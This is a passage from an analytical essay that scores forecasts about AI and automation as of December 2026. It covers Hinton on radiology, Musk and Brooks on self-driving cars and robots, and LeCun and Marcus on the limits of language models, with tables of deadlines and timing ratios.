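| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 19 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 25 |

Seven years after Hinton's talk, every radiology training place was full. As long as there are more suitable applicants than places, the number of new radiologists depends on how many places hospitals offer. Hinton could therefore have put off hundreds of students without reducing the number of radiologists, although programmes would have had fewer good candidates to choose from.

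The number of applicants has since fallen, by 15.5% between 2023 and 2026, according to the APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. There were still 2,032 applicants, about 1.6 for each place. The decline began soon after the release of ChatGPT, so a newer fear of AI may be part of the reason, but the decline came too late to be mainly the result of Hinton's 2016 remark. The radiologist Tonie Reincke told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries talk of replacement may discourage students and make the shortage worse. With 25 of 1,239 places empty, that effect is still very small.

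### If training had stopped in 2016

If American hospitals had taken Hinton's advice and admitted no new radiology residents after 2016, but had let those already in training finish, the country would have lost five classes of new radiologists by the end of 2026. A radiology residency lasts four years after a preliminary year of general medicine, and most graduates then spend at least a year on a subspecialty. Residents who started in 2017 would therefore have begun independent practice in 2022, and those who started in 2021 would have done so in 2026.

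AuntMinnie reports 1,090 radiology residency places in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, so a class in those years had roughly 1,300 people. Without five of these classes, there would be about 6,500 fewer radiologists, or one in six of the present workforce. HealthManagement (2025) estimates the existing shortage at about 1,500, so it would now be around 8,000. If hospitals had also sent home their existing residents, about 5,000 more radiologists would be missing.

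These are rough figures. Some radiologists would have postponed retirement, hospitals would have recruited more from abroad, and a crisis might have pushed regulators to approve software faster. But if AI saved every radiologist 10% of their working time, as in the calculation above, the time saved would do the work of only about 3,800 people. Hospitals would also have lost the residents, who numbered 5,630 in 2024 and do a good deal of the daily work under supervision.

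Hospitals may need to train radiologists even when the software is very good. Kay Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, has seen young doctors write reports close to a senior's standard with AI and fall back to their old level without it. She wants them to read each scan themselves before comparing their answer with the software's.

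The advice was also risky because hospitals could not have undone its effects quickly. If they had waited until 2021 to see whether the five-year forecast came true and reopened their programmes the next year, the first new radiologists would have started work in 2027. Continuing to train radiologists was much less risky, because if Hinton had been right, the country would have had several thousand doctors with an outdated specialty who could have retrained for another one.

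## Elon Musk and Rodney Brooks on self-driving cars and robots

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has set a new deadline for self-driving cars almost every year since 2013 and has missed nearly all of them. He expected cars to drive themselves within a year or two. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot, published his own predicted dates in a single post on 1 January 2018 and has publicly scored them every year since. He thought it would be 2032 at the earliest before a driverless taxi could go to any address in even part of one city.

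### Musk's deadlines

Musk made most of his forecasts on recorded earnings calls, at investor events or in interviews, so there is little dispute about the wording. The table scores six of the more specific ones as of December 2026.

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | December 2017 | Not met | above 8 |
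| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | December 2020 | Not met | above 4.5 |
| October 2024 | The Cybercab is in production | December 2026 | On time (April 2026) | 0.7 |
| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin with no human supervision | June 2025 | Late (January 2026) | 2.4 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | December 2025 | Not met | above 3 |
| January 2026 | Driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the US | December 2026 | Open | none yet |

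In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves, and Musk said one would demonstrate this by driving across America by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls or the charger. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports that he repeated the promise in 2017. In February 2018 he told investors that the drive could probably happen in "three months, six months at the outside". Tesla has never done the demonstration. According to CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking*, Musk said in 2019 that the company could have done it the year before by gaming the test, and that customers' own cars would manage the trip later that year.

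Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was less absurd than it sounds, because Tesla didn't have to build a million taxis. He planned for owners to add their own cars to a taxi network after a software update, so the forecast depended almost entirely on whether the software would be ready. *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020* quotes him as "very confident", except about places where regulators had not yet approved the cars. The forecast was wrong even with that exception, because Tesla had no driverless taxis anywhere until 2026, including in Texas, where it faces few regulatory obstacles. Fortune (2025) adds that Tesla has upgraded the cars' computer twice since 2019, which suggests that the earlier hardware wasn't good enough either.

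Musk was right about the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It went into production in April 2026 and began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September. He also said in June 2025 that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the end of the month, and one did. As chief executive, Musk could come close to guaranteeing these forecasts, because Tesla runs the factory and could choose the route.

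### A wait that stayed short

Musk's forecasts of full autonomy are more revealing because he kept making them. The next table compares the wait he promised with the time until Tesla first gave taxi rides without a supervisor in the car, in January 2026. This endpoint is generous to Musk, since he usually promised much more than a few taxis in one city.

| Made | Forecast | Promised wait | Actual wait | Timing ratio |
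|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | 24 months | 121 months | 5 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving "next year" | 14 months | 87 months | 6 |
| July 2020 | The basics of driving anywhere in any conditions | 6 months | 66 months | 11 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than people | 11 months | 60 months | 5 |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving | 5 months | 30 months | 6 |
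| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 14 months | 15 months (Texas only) | 1 |

After 2017, Musk promised shorter waits, though his missed forecasts should have led him to promise longer ones. The public could not correct for his optimism by multiplying every promised wait by the same number, because the right number ranged from 1 to 11. His October 2024 forecast was off by only about three weeks for Texas, but in California, Tesla still has a driver in every taxi.

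Of Musk's early forecasts, the one with the longest timeline came closest. In October 2014 he predicted that in 2023 people would be able to fall asleep in a car and wake up at their destination. If a ride in a Tesla taxi counts, the actual wait was about 1.2 times as long as he predicted. A year later he shortened his forecast for full autonomy to three years.

Musk seems to have understood why the problem was hard. At the TED conference in 2017 he said that a car that works 99.9% of the time isn't good enough, because nobody will sleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand trips. Someone who makes two trips a day would crash about every 16 months. Yet in the same talk he said that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In February 2019 he was "certain" that by the end of the year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a car park and drive to the destination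 without help. That didn't happen, so if "certain" means 100%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Other industry executives shared Musk's optimism. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 chart of 20 executives' forecasts about self-driving cars. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's reckoning none had come true. Musk stands out for how often he renewed his promise. Fortune (2024) reports that when the head of TED challenged him about this in 2022, he answered, "I don't want to blow your mind, but I'm not always right."

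People spent money based on the dates Musk predicted. Many customers paid in advance for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which still requires the driver to watch the road. In 2023, investors sued over the missed timelines, but a judge dismissed the case the next year, accepting Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery".

### Tesla's service in December 2026

Tesla's taxis now run without a supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas, five in Texas (Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio) and three in Florida (Miami, Orlando and Tampa). Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, attributes the concentration to those states' lighter rules. Only some of the Austin cars lost their supervisors in January, and the whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without them until August, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi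 fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. If the January 2025 forecast was about the whole fleet, its ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.7.

Growth since then has been fast. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that total unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September, and the total had passed 3.3 million by late October. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether this included supervised driving. Tesla overtook its main rival Waymo on the Texas register of driverless vehicles in November and had 1,958 registered there by 4 December, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

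That is still about 0.2% of the million Musk forecast for 2020. The eight metropolitan areas hold roughly a tenth of the American population, and the service covers only part of each (24 square miles around Tampa, for example). His forecast that it would cover a quarter to half of the country by the end of 2026 is therefore almost certain to fail.

Private owners have gained much less, and none of them can legally sleep while the car drives. Tesla said in October that it might sell Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year, but *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) says buyers would not be able to use them.

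### How Brooks keeps score

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, wanted to correct a habit he had noticed, which is that people underestimate how long it takes for a new technology to spread after the first demonstration. He labelled his forecasts in three ways:

- **NET** ("no earlier than") means the event will not happen before that year.
- **BY** means it will happen by that year.
- **NIML** ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

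Brooks promised to review his predictions every 1 January until 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and adds only comments and colours: green if the date was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

Musk and Kurzweil never committed themselves as Brooks did, though scoring oneself in public may not improve forecasts. But Brooks's labels make his record look better than it should. A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is correct if the event happens after the given date or never happens. Of his 18 forecasts about cars and road transport, 14 have only a NET date and three are labeled "not in my lifetime" (NIML), so 17 of the 18 can fail only if something arrives too soon. Someone who had labeled all 18 "NET 2050" would have an excellent record so far. Forecasts with both a NET date and a BY date, the latest the event should happen, deserve more credit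 because they can fail if the event comes too early or too late.

In mid-2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* also gave colour-coded scores to seven forecasts whose dates had not yet passed. His reasons are mostly sensible, but a scorer should leave those forecasts open until their dates pass. In the next table, "held" means that the event had not happened before its "no earlier than" (NET) date.

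| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi with fixed stops in a major US city | NET 2021 | Held, or too cautious by three months | 0.9 if too cautious |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Held | none |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Open | none yet |
| A driverless taxi to any address in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Too cautious (2024) | 0.5 |
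| Popular press stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | On time | at most 1 |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Open, or on time if language models count | none yet |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory, in use | 2025 | On time | about 1 |
| A lab robot that can deliver a parcel from van to hallway | NET 2025 | Held | none |
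| A lab robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Held | none |

### Brooks on deep learning and robots

Brooks's forecast about the press came true as worded. In January 2019, for instance, MIT Technology Review suggested that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end. But the forecast was only about what journalists would write, and they turned out to be wrong. Brooks also predicted that, no earlier than 2021, investors would lose faith in start-ups that simply added deep learning to an existing business, and that something newer would then take over. Together, these predictions describe a decline in deep learning's reputation, which is close to the opposite of what happened after ChatGPT came out.

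Brooks gives himself credit for predicting a "next big thing" that would go "beyond deep learning". Language models took off in 2023 and rest on a paper from June 2017, which fits his comment that the key work would already be in print. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them in the same scorecard as neural networks with many more layers. His prediction was on time if "beyond" means only "after". The more natural reading is that something would replace deep learning, which has not happened yet, though he has until the end of 2027.

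Brooks judged himself more harshly on conversational agents. He decided that he had been too optimistic, because chatbots have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. This seems too strict. By 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and most users would probably say it did what he had forecast.

Physical robots are Brooks's own field, and his forecasts about them have proved the most accurate. iRobot has put 55 million cleaning machines into homes, so he knows the problems that clutter and stairs cause. As of January 2026, he knew of no laboratory robot that could navigate a cluttered home and handle even a single step, and none that could take a parcel from a van into a house. He calls the popular videos of dancing humanoids "theater" because the robots have rehearsed each movement for that exact floor. He also notes that in companies' live demonstrations of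 robots handling objects, a human operator controls the robots remotely.

Musk was much bolder about robots too. In 2022 he hoped to have Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, ready for production in 2023. Tesla was still installing the production lines in April 2026, so that forecast has a ratio of at least 2.

Brooks's new robot forecasts from 2025 are less careful than his old ones. He predicted, for example, that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He may well be right, but the forecast can't be scored because he doesn't say how dexterous robots would have to be to prove him wrong. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that could compete with humanoids for customers.

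### Waymo's record

Waymo, which neither Musk nor Brooks runs, is the company that has done the most to settle their disagreement. Owned by Google's parent Alphabet, it provides more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week. It operated in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, now counts 15, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13.

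Waymo's cars also seem to crash much less than human drivers. The company's own analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), found 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about 185 instead of 1,026. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) advises some caution about the method.

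A separate study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data for autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only a very large error in the method could eliminate a gap of this size.

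Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the company stopped using them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to return in late July. On 11 November, after more cars entered work zones and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order didn't cover. It can still use city streets.

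The ban and the safety figures are compatible. A low crash rate shows that the cars can handle ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all of the miles. Closed lanes and police officers' signals are rare, so mistakes in responding to them hardly affect the average, but most human drivers know what to do. Anyone who promises a car that can drive everywhere is promising one that can handle these situations too.

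### Does a car with remote helpers drive itself?

Brooks agrees that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would not arrive before 2032, and that it came eight years early. But he doesn't count it, because people help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. He calls his response "hemming and hawing", a phrase he uses when the public thinks something has arrived but the companies have delivered less than they promised.

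There is good evidence that human help matters to self-driving cars. When much of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. Brooks also describes using his body to hold back an empty Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a delivery lorry outside his house. He thinks cars request help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure.

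Critics say that Brooks's definition is too strict, and for this forecast they are right. In 2018 he described a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area", and added that Uber and conventional taxis could already do this. He didn't mention remote staff, and few people in 2018 would have said that a taxi with an empty driver's seat had a driver. He appeals to "level 4" on the scale of the engineering society SAE, at which no human needs to take over. But SAE distinguishes remote driving from remote advice, and a level 4 car may receive advice. Brooks has also never said how rare the help must be for him to accept the car as driverless.

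His definition makes more sense as a point about money. Driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because nobody would pay a driver, and remote staff use up part of that saving. Suppose a car averages 12 miles an hour and needs 30 seconds of help every five miles, or once every 25 minutes. One person could then look after as many as 50 cars if the requests were evenly spread. Even if cars needed help fairly often, a company would save most of the labour cost of driving, though it would need spare staff for days like 20 December.

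Brooks sometimes judges his forecasts in ways that can hurt his own record. He was strict about conversational agents, and lost a success as a result. He also relaxed his rule for the forecast about 50 cities, and will count taxis that have remote help. This probably won't make the forecast fail, because Waymo would have to more than triple its number of areas in 2027. But Waymo has almost done so in 2026, when Brooks expected the number only to double, and suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler are among the 100 biggest cities, so the forecast is less safe than he thinks.

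The same dispute affects Brooks's first taxi forecast. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Under Brooks's own rule, a forecast he dated NET 2021 turns red if the event happens in 2020. He didn't accept that it had happened, and in January 2021 he offered technology reporters a list of questions to ask before repeating a company's press release. He has a better case here, since a group of suburbs is arguably not a major city.

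Brooks has been clearly wrong about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its Cybercabs, taxis without steering wheels, were "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla began unsupervised rides that month, and the Cybercab had paying passengers eight months later. Musk had missed so many deadlines by then that it was reasonable to doubt the next one, but his past errors were weak evidence about what Tesla's newest software could do.

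### How the definition changes the verdict

Many arguments about who was right are really about what the forecasts meant.

| What counts as self-driving | When it arrived | Musk in 2015: "complete autonomy" in two years | Brooks in 2018: a taxi to any address, NET 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private car that goes anywhere while its owner sleeps | Not yet | Not met, ratio above 5.5 | Does not apply |
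| A taxi in a mapped area with no human help | Not yet, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell | Not met, ratio above 5.5 | Open |
| A taxi in a mapped area with remote help | 2024 for Waymo in San Francisco, 2026 for Tesla in Austin | Late, ratio 5 | Too cautious, ratio 0.5 |

The first definition fits Musk's words best, because he was selling cars to private owners and said in January 2016 that they would be able to summon one from across the country within two years. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) reviews his forecasts from that month. The third definition fits Brooks's words best, because he specified a taxi and allowed a restricted area. By their own wording, Musk was far too optimistic about private cars and Brooks was far too pessimistic about taxis.

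Both men's forecasts can also be compared with a single event, the opening of Waymo's San Francisco service to everyone in mid-2024. Musk's date of December 2017 was six and a half years too early, and Brooks's date of 2032 was seven and a half years too late. Musk still does worse on the timing ratio, because he missed by that much on a forecast of only two years. The comparison also understates Musk's error, since he had promised much more than a taxi service in one city, and Waymo is not his company. But it understates Brooks's error too. "No earlier than 2032" was the earliest date he thought possible, so the date he actually expected must have been later.

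## Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus on the limits of language models

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are known for their scepticism about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks and spent 12 years at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought.

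LeCun and Marcus both object to one method of building intelligent machines: training a neural network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then repeatedly enlarging the network. Neither thinks intelligent machines are impossible, and LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that there was "no question" machines would eventually surpass people in every domain. He usually said language models would "never" do something, so his claims have no timing ratio.

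| LeCun's claim | What would settle it | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No text-trained model will learn that an object moves with the table under it | A text-trained model that answers such questions | Too cautious (2023) |
| Models that write word by word "cannot be made factual" | An agreed error rate, which he did not give | Unscorable |
| Language models will never reach human intelligence | A language model with the full range of human abilities | Open |
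| Language models cannot ask the new questions that science needs | An agreed test of what counts as a new question | Unscorable |

### The object on the table

In the same interview, LeCun gave the example of an object resting on a table. Anyone can see that if you push the table, the object will move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model that learns only from text would never learn it, even a "GPT 5000".

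ChatGPT came out ten months later. The nearest published test is in *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023), which records questions about a vase in the middle of a table one metre across. ChatGPT correctly answered that pushing the vase 51 centimetres in any direction would make it fall off, since the edge is 50 centimetres away. It added that a metal vase might only get a few dents. The vase moves and the table stays still, unlike in LeCun's example, but both questions require the same kind of knowledge. Current chatbots also answer LeCun's exact question correctly.

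West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of basic mechanics. The older model behind ChatGPT had shown something close to a minimal understanding, while GPT-4 came close to expert level, with a few notable exceptions.

LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes down what happens to a cup when somebody pushes the table it is on. But people do write about waiters with trays, cargo on ships and luggage on trains. A model trained on millions of such passages predicts the next word better if it learns what they have in common, which is that objects usually move with whatever they are resting on.

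In 2022, LeCun said that the model would never learn the fact at all. His defenders can say that describing a table is not the same as understanding one, and that a chatbot still can't clear the dishes. That is a fair point about robots, but it doesn't support his claim.

### Why LeCun called language models "doomed"

LeCun later gave a more general argument, which a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces from his posts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

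(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A model that gets 99% of its tokens right would therefore produce a correct answer of that length about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting e to 0.001 raises the chance to 0.37, but for an answer of 10,000 tokens it falls to about 0.00005. LeCun concluded that training can reduce the problem but never eliminate it, and that the solution is to stop generating text token by token. He also called such models "not controllable" in his slides for a seminar at New York University, according to PPC Land.

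The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument assumes e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them.

In practice, the risk of error varies a lot from token to token. Most words in an answer are easy to get right or could be replaced by others that are just as good. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can ruin it, and each does so 1% of the time, the answer is right 82% of the time.

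Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption. Errors probably cluster, because a model makes many more mistakes on subjects it doesn't know. Suppose all of a model's errors fall in one answer out of ten, and a tenth of the tokens in that answer are wrong. The average error rate is 1% per token, but nine answers out of ten are right, however long they are.

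LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes how a model runs the same computation on the text so far for every new token and carries no hidden state from one token to the next. A mistake therefore remains in the text the model processes as it continues. The model may build on the mistake, but it can also detect it and backtrack. Since 2024, companies have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning in which they often backtrack this way.

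Miranda suggests modelling this as a system that moves between being on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its long-run share of time on track is r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that share is 91%, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million.

An outside check helps even more. Suppose the model writes its 1,000 tokens in ten equal parts, and a program tests each part and returns any that are wrong for another attempt. With e still at 0.01, a part is right on the first attempt only 37% of the time. But with up to ten attempts at each part, all ten parts come out right 90% of the time, and the model writes less than three times as much text on average.

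This example assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. Programmers can come fairly close to that by running code against tests, and mathematicians can use proof checkers such as Lean. Nobody has a program that can check a biography or a legal opinion this way, so LeCun's argument is much stronger for that kind of writing.

### What long tasks show

Miranda proposes measuring whether real systems follow LeCun's formula or the one with recovery, but gives no results. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, provides the best available evidence. It estimates the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that this length reached three hours in April 2026. Most forecasters had expected it to reach three hours at the end of the year.

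A model might write 50,000 tokens during a task like that. If its errors were independent and it could never correct them, it could make no more than about one error per 220,000 tokens and still succeed 80% of the time. It seems more likely that models make many more errors than this and correct most of them.

Language models are still unreliable, though. A company can't leave a worker unsupervised if that worker fails at one task in five. If failures come at a constant rate per hour of work, which is LeCun's formula with hours in place of tokens, a model that completes 80% of three-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks that take about eight minutes. That figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, but it shows how far an impressive result can be from the reliability people expect of a calculator.

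Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues more carefully that every task has a ceiling on reliability, which depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the model could resolve from its context. More context can close part of the gap to perfect reliability, but the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself. Generating text token by token lowers the ceiling further, by an amount that depends on how closely the parts of the output are connected. This supports LeCun's view that scale alone won't bring perfect reliability. But a ceiling can be high enough for most uses, and an ambiguous request would confuse a person too, so the argument doesn't show that the models are doomed.

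### LeCun's case for other designs

LeCun thinks machines should learn mainly by watching the world. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. The child has therefore taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as the text that companies use to train a large language model. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that text.

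The comparison shows that children get far more out of their data than language models do. According to The Decoder, LeCun notes that children learn about gravity and object permanence within a few months. But the comparison is weaker evidence that vision is necessary. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, since one moment looks almost exactly like the next. People born blind receive none of this visual data and still know what happens to a cup on a moving table, though they can learn it by touch.

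LeCun doesn't want machines to predict video pixel by pixel, because the world is too messy. A system watching a tree in the wind would waste computation guessing where each leaf goes. In his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), the network turns its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, which can leave out the leaves. A machine could then try out different actions in its model of the world and choose the one with the best predicted result.

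LeCun has founded a company, AMI, to build these world models. In the podcast *EP20* (December 2025), he said the plan to reach superintelligence by training up language models is "just never going to work". PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reports a similar claim about human intelligence. Both claims are unresolved, and they will be hard to judge even if human-level AI arrives. Companies already add images, tools and new kinds of training to their language models, so LeCun could say that a successful system was no longer the kind he meant.

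LeCun's designs may well prove better for robots, which have progressed much more slowly than chatbots. That would be a success for him, but his claim about the table would still be wrong.

### Marcus marks his own forecasts

Marcus has given far more deadlines than LeCun, and he publicly reviews his forecasts each year. The table lists some of his more testable forecasts ("held" again means the event had not happened).

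| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | December 2024 | Not met (more than 20) |
| March 2024 | No GPT-5, or a disappointing one | December 2024 | Held |
| January 2025 | No artificial general intelligence (AGI) | December 2025 | Held |
| January 2025 | No system solves more than four of ten hard tasks | December 2025 | Held |
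| January 2025 | AI companies' valuations "could well" start to fall | December 2025 | Not met |
| For 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | December 2027 | Open |

The first two come from a list of seven forecasts for 2024. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model, which is too generous. Companies released more than 20 models that year with about as much training computation as GPT-4. He was right that GPT-5 would not appear, when many people expected it. But he listed this under "no massive advance", and the first reasoning models, which many researchers consider a bigger step than GPT-5, came out that year. Whether he was right about "modest" profits and "modest lasting" adoption by companies depends on what counts as modest.

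Marcus has admitted some errors. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, and it did so at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He also conceded that he had overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024. His suggestion that OpenAI might someday look like WeWork, the office-rental company that collapsed, has no date, so it can't be scored.

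Marcus made 25 forecasts for 2025 and sorted them by confidence: 17 high, six medium and two low. By his own count, 16 of the 17 high-confidence forecasts (94%) came true, which is about the rate to expect from someone who is very sure. He also told readers which forecasts to rely on by sorting them.

Most of the forecasts were easy, however. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. In three of the 17, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations (invented facts) and "reasoning flubs" would "continue to haunt" the technology. These three are nearly the same forecast, and none has a threshold, so a model could have become ten times more accurate without proving him wrong. His forecast of "No AGI" was a better test, because Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any person by around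 the end of 2025.

One outside check covers a much larger set of claims. davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. They found him more right than wrong on claims the evidence could settle, and most accurate when he was specific and technical. The models may have been biased against a critic of language models, but that would have lowered his score. A bigger problem is that many of his claims describe faults that models already had, and being right about those is easier than forecasting. One of his predictions also fared very badly in the few months just after the audit ended.

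### Did scaling disappoint?

Marcus has argued since 2022 that making language models bigger would stop yielding much improvement. For a while this looked wrong. In 2020 he had published a list of simple questions that the early model GPT-2 answered incorrectly. For example, when two trophies were on a table and one more was added, it gave the total as five. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* says that a bigger model usually got such questions right, critics found slightly harder ones, and the next model got those right too.

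By late 2024, industry insiders were saying that the gains from making models larger were shrinking. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that companies had spent around half a trillion dollars on pure scaling and that it had failed to produce AGI. GPT-5 came out later that year, in August, and Fortune (2025) treated the disappointment with it as a warning sign for AI investment.

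Marcus deserves credit for saying this when the opposite view was fashionable, but his claim was only about "pure" scaling. Companies also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, gave them more time to think, and built software that let them work as agents. Todd thinks these methods and the original kind of scaling have all kept working. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Anyone who took Marcus to mean that progress would soon slow would have been badly wrong.

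Marcus can reply that he never ruled out progress by other routes. He has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules. A language model that writes proofs for Lean to check is roughly this kind of hybrid.

### "Pure fantasy"

On the podcast Moonshots in July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one to two years, according to the podcast's summary (Moonshots, 2025). In the transcript he says, "This math thing is going to happen." Todd reports that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

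A year later, in July 2026, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about reversing polynomial equations that had been open since 1939. An Anthropic employee announced the result on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Only four months earlier, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) had described mathematicians imagining "a far-off future" in which AI supplied every proof they could want.

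In September, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By his account, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed in November.

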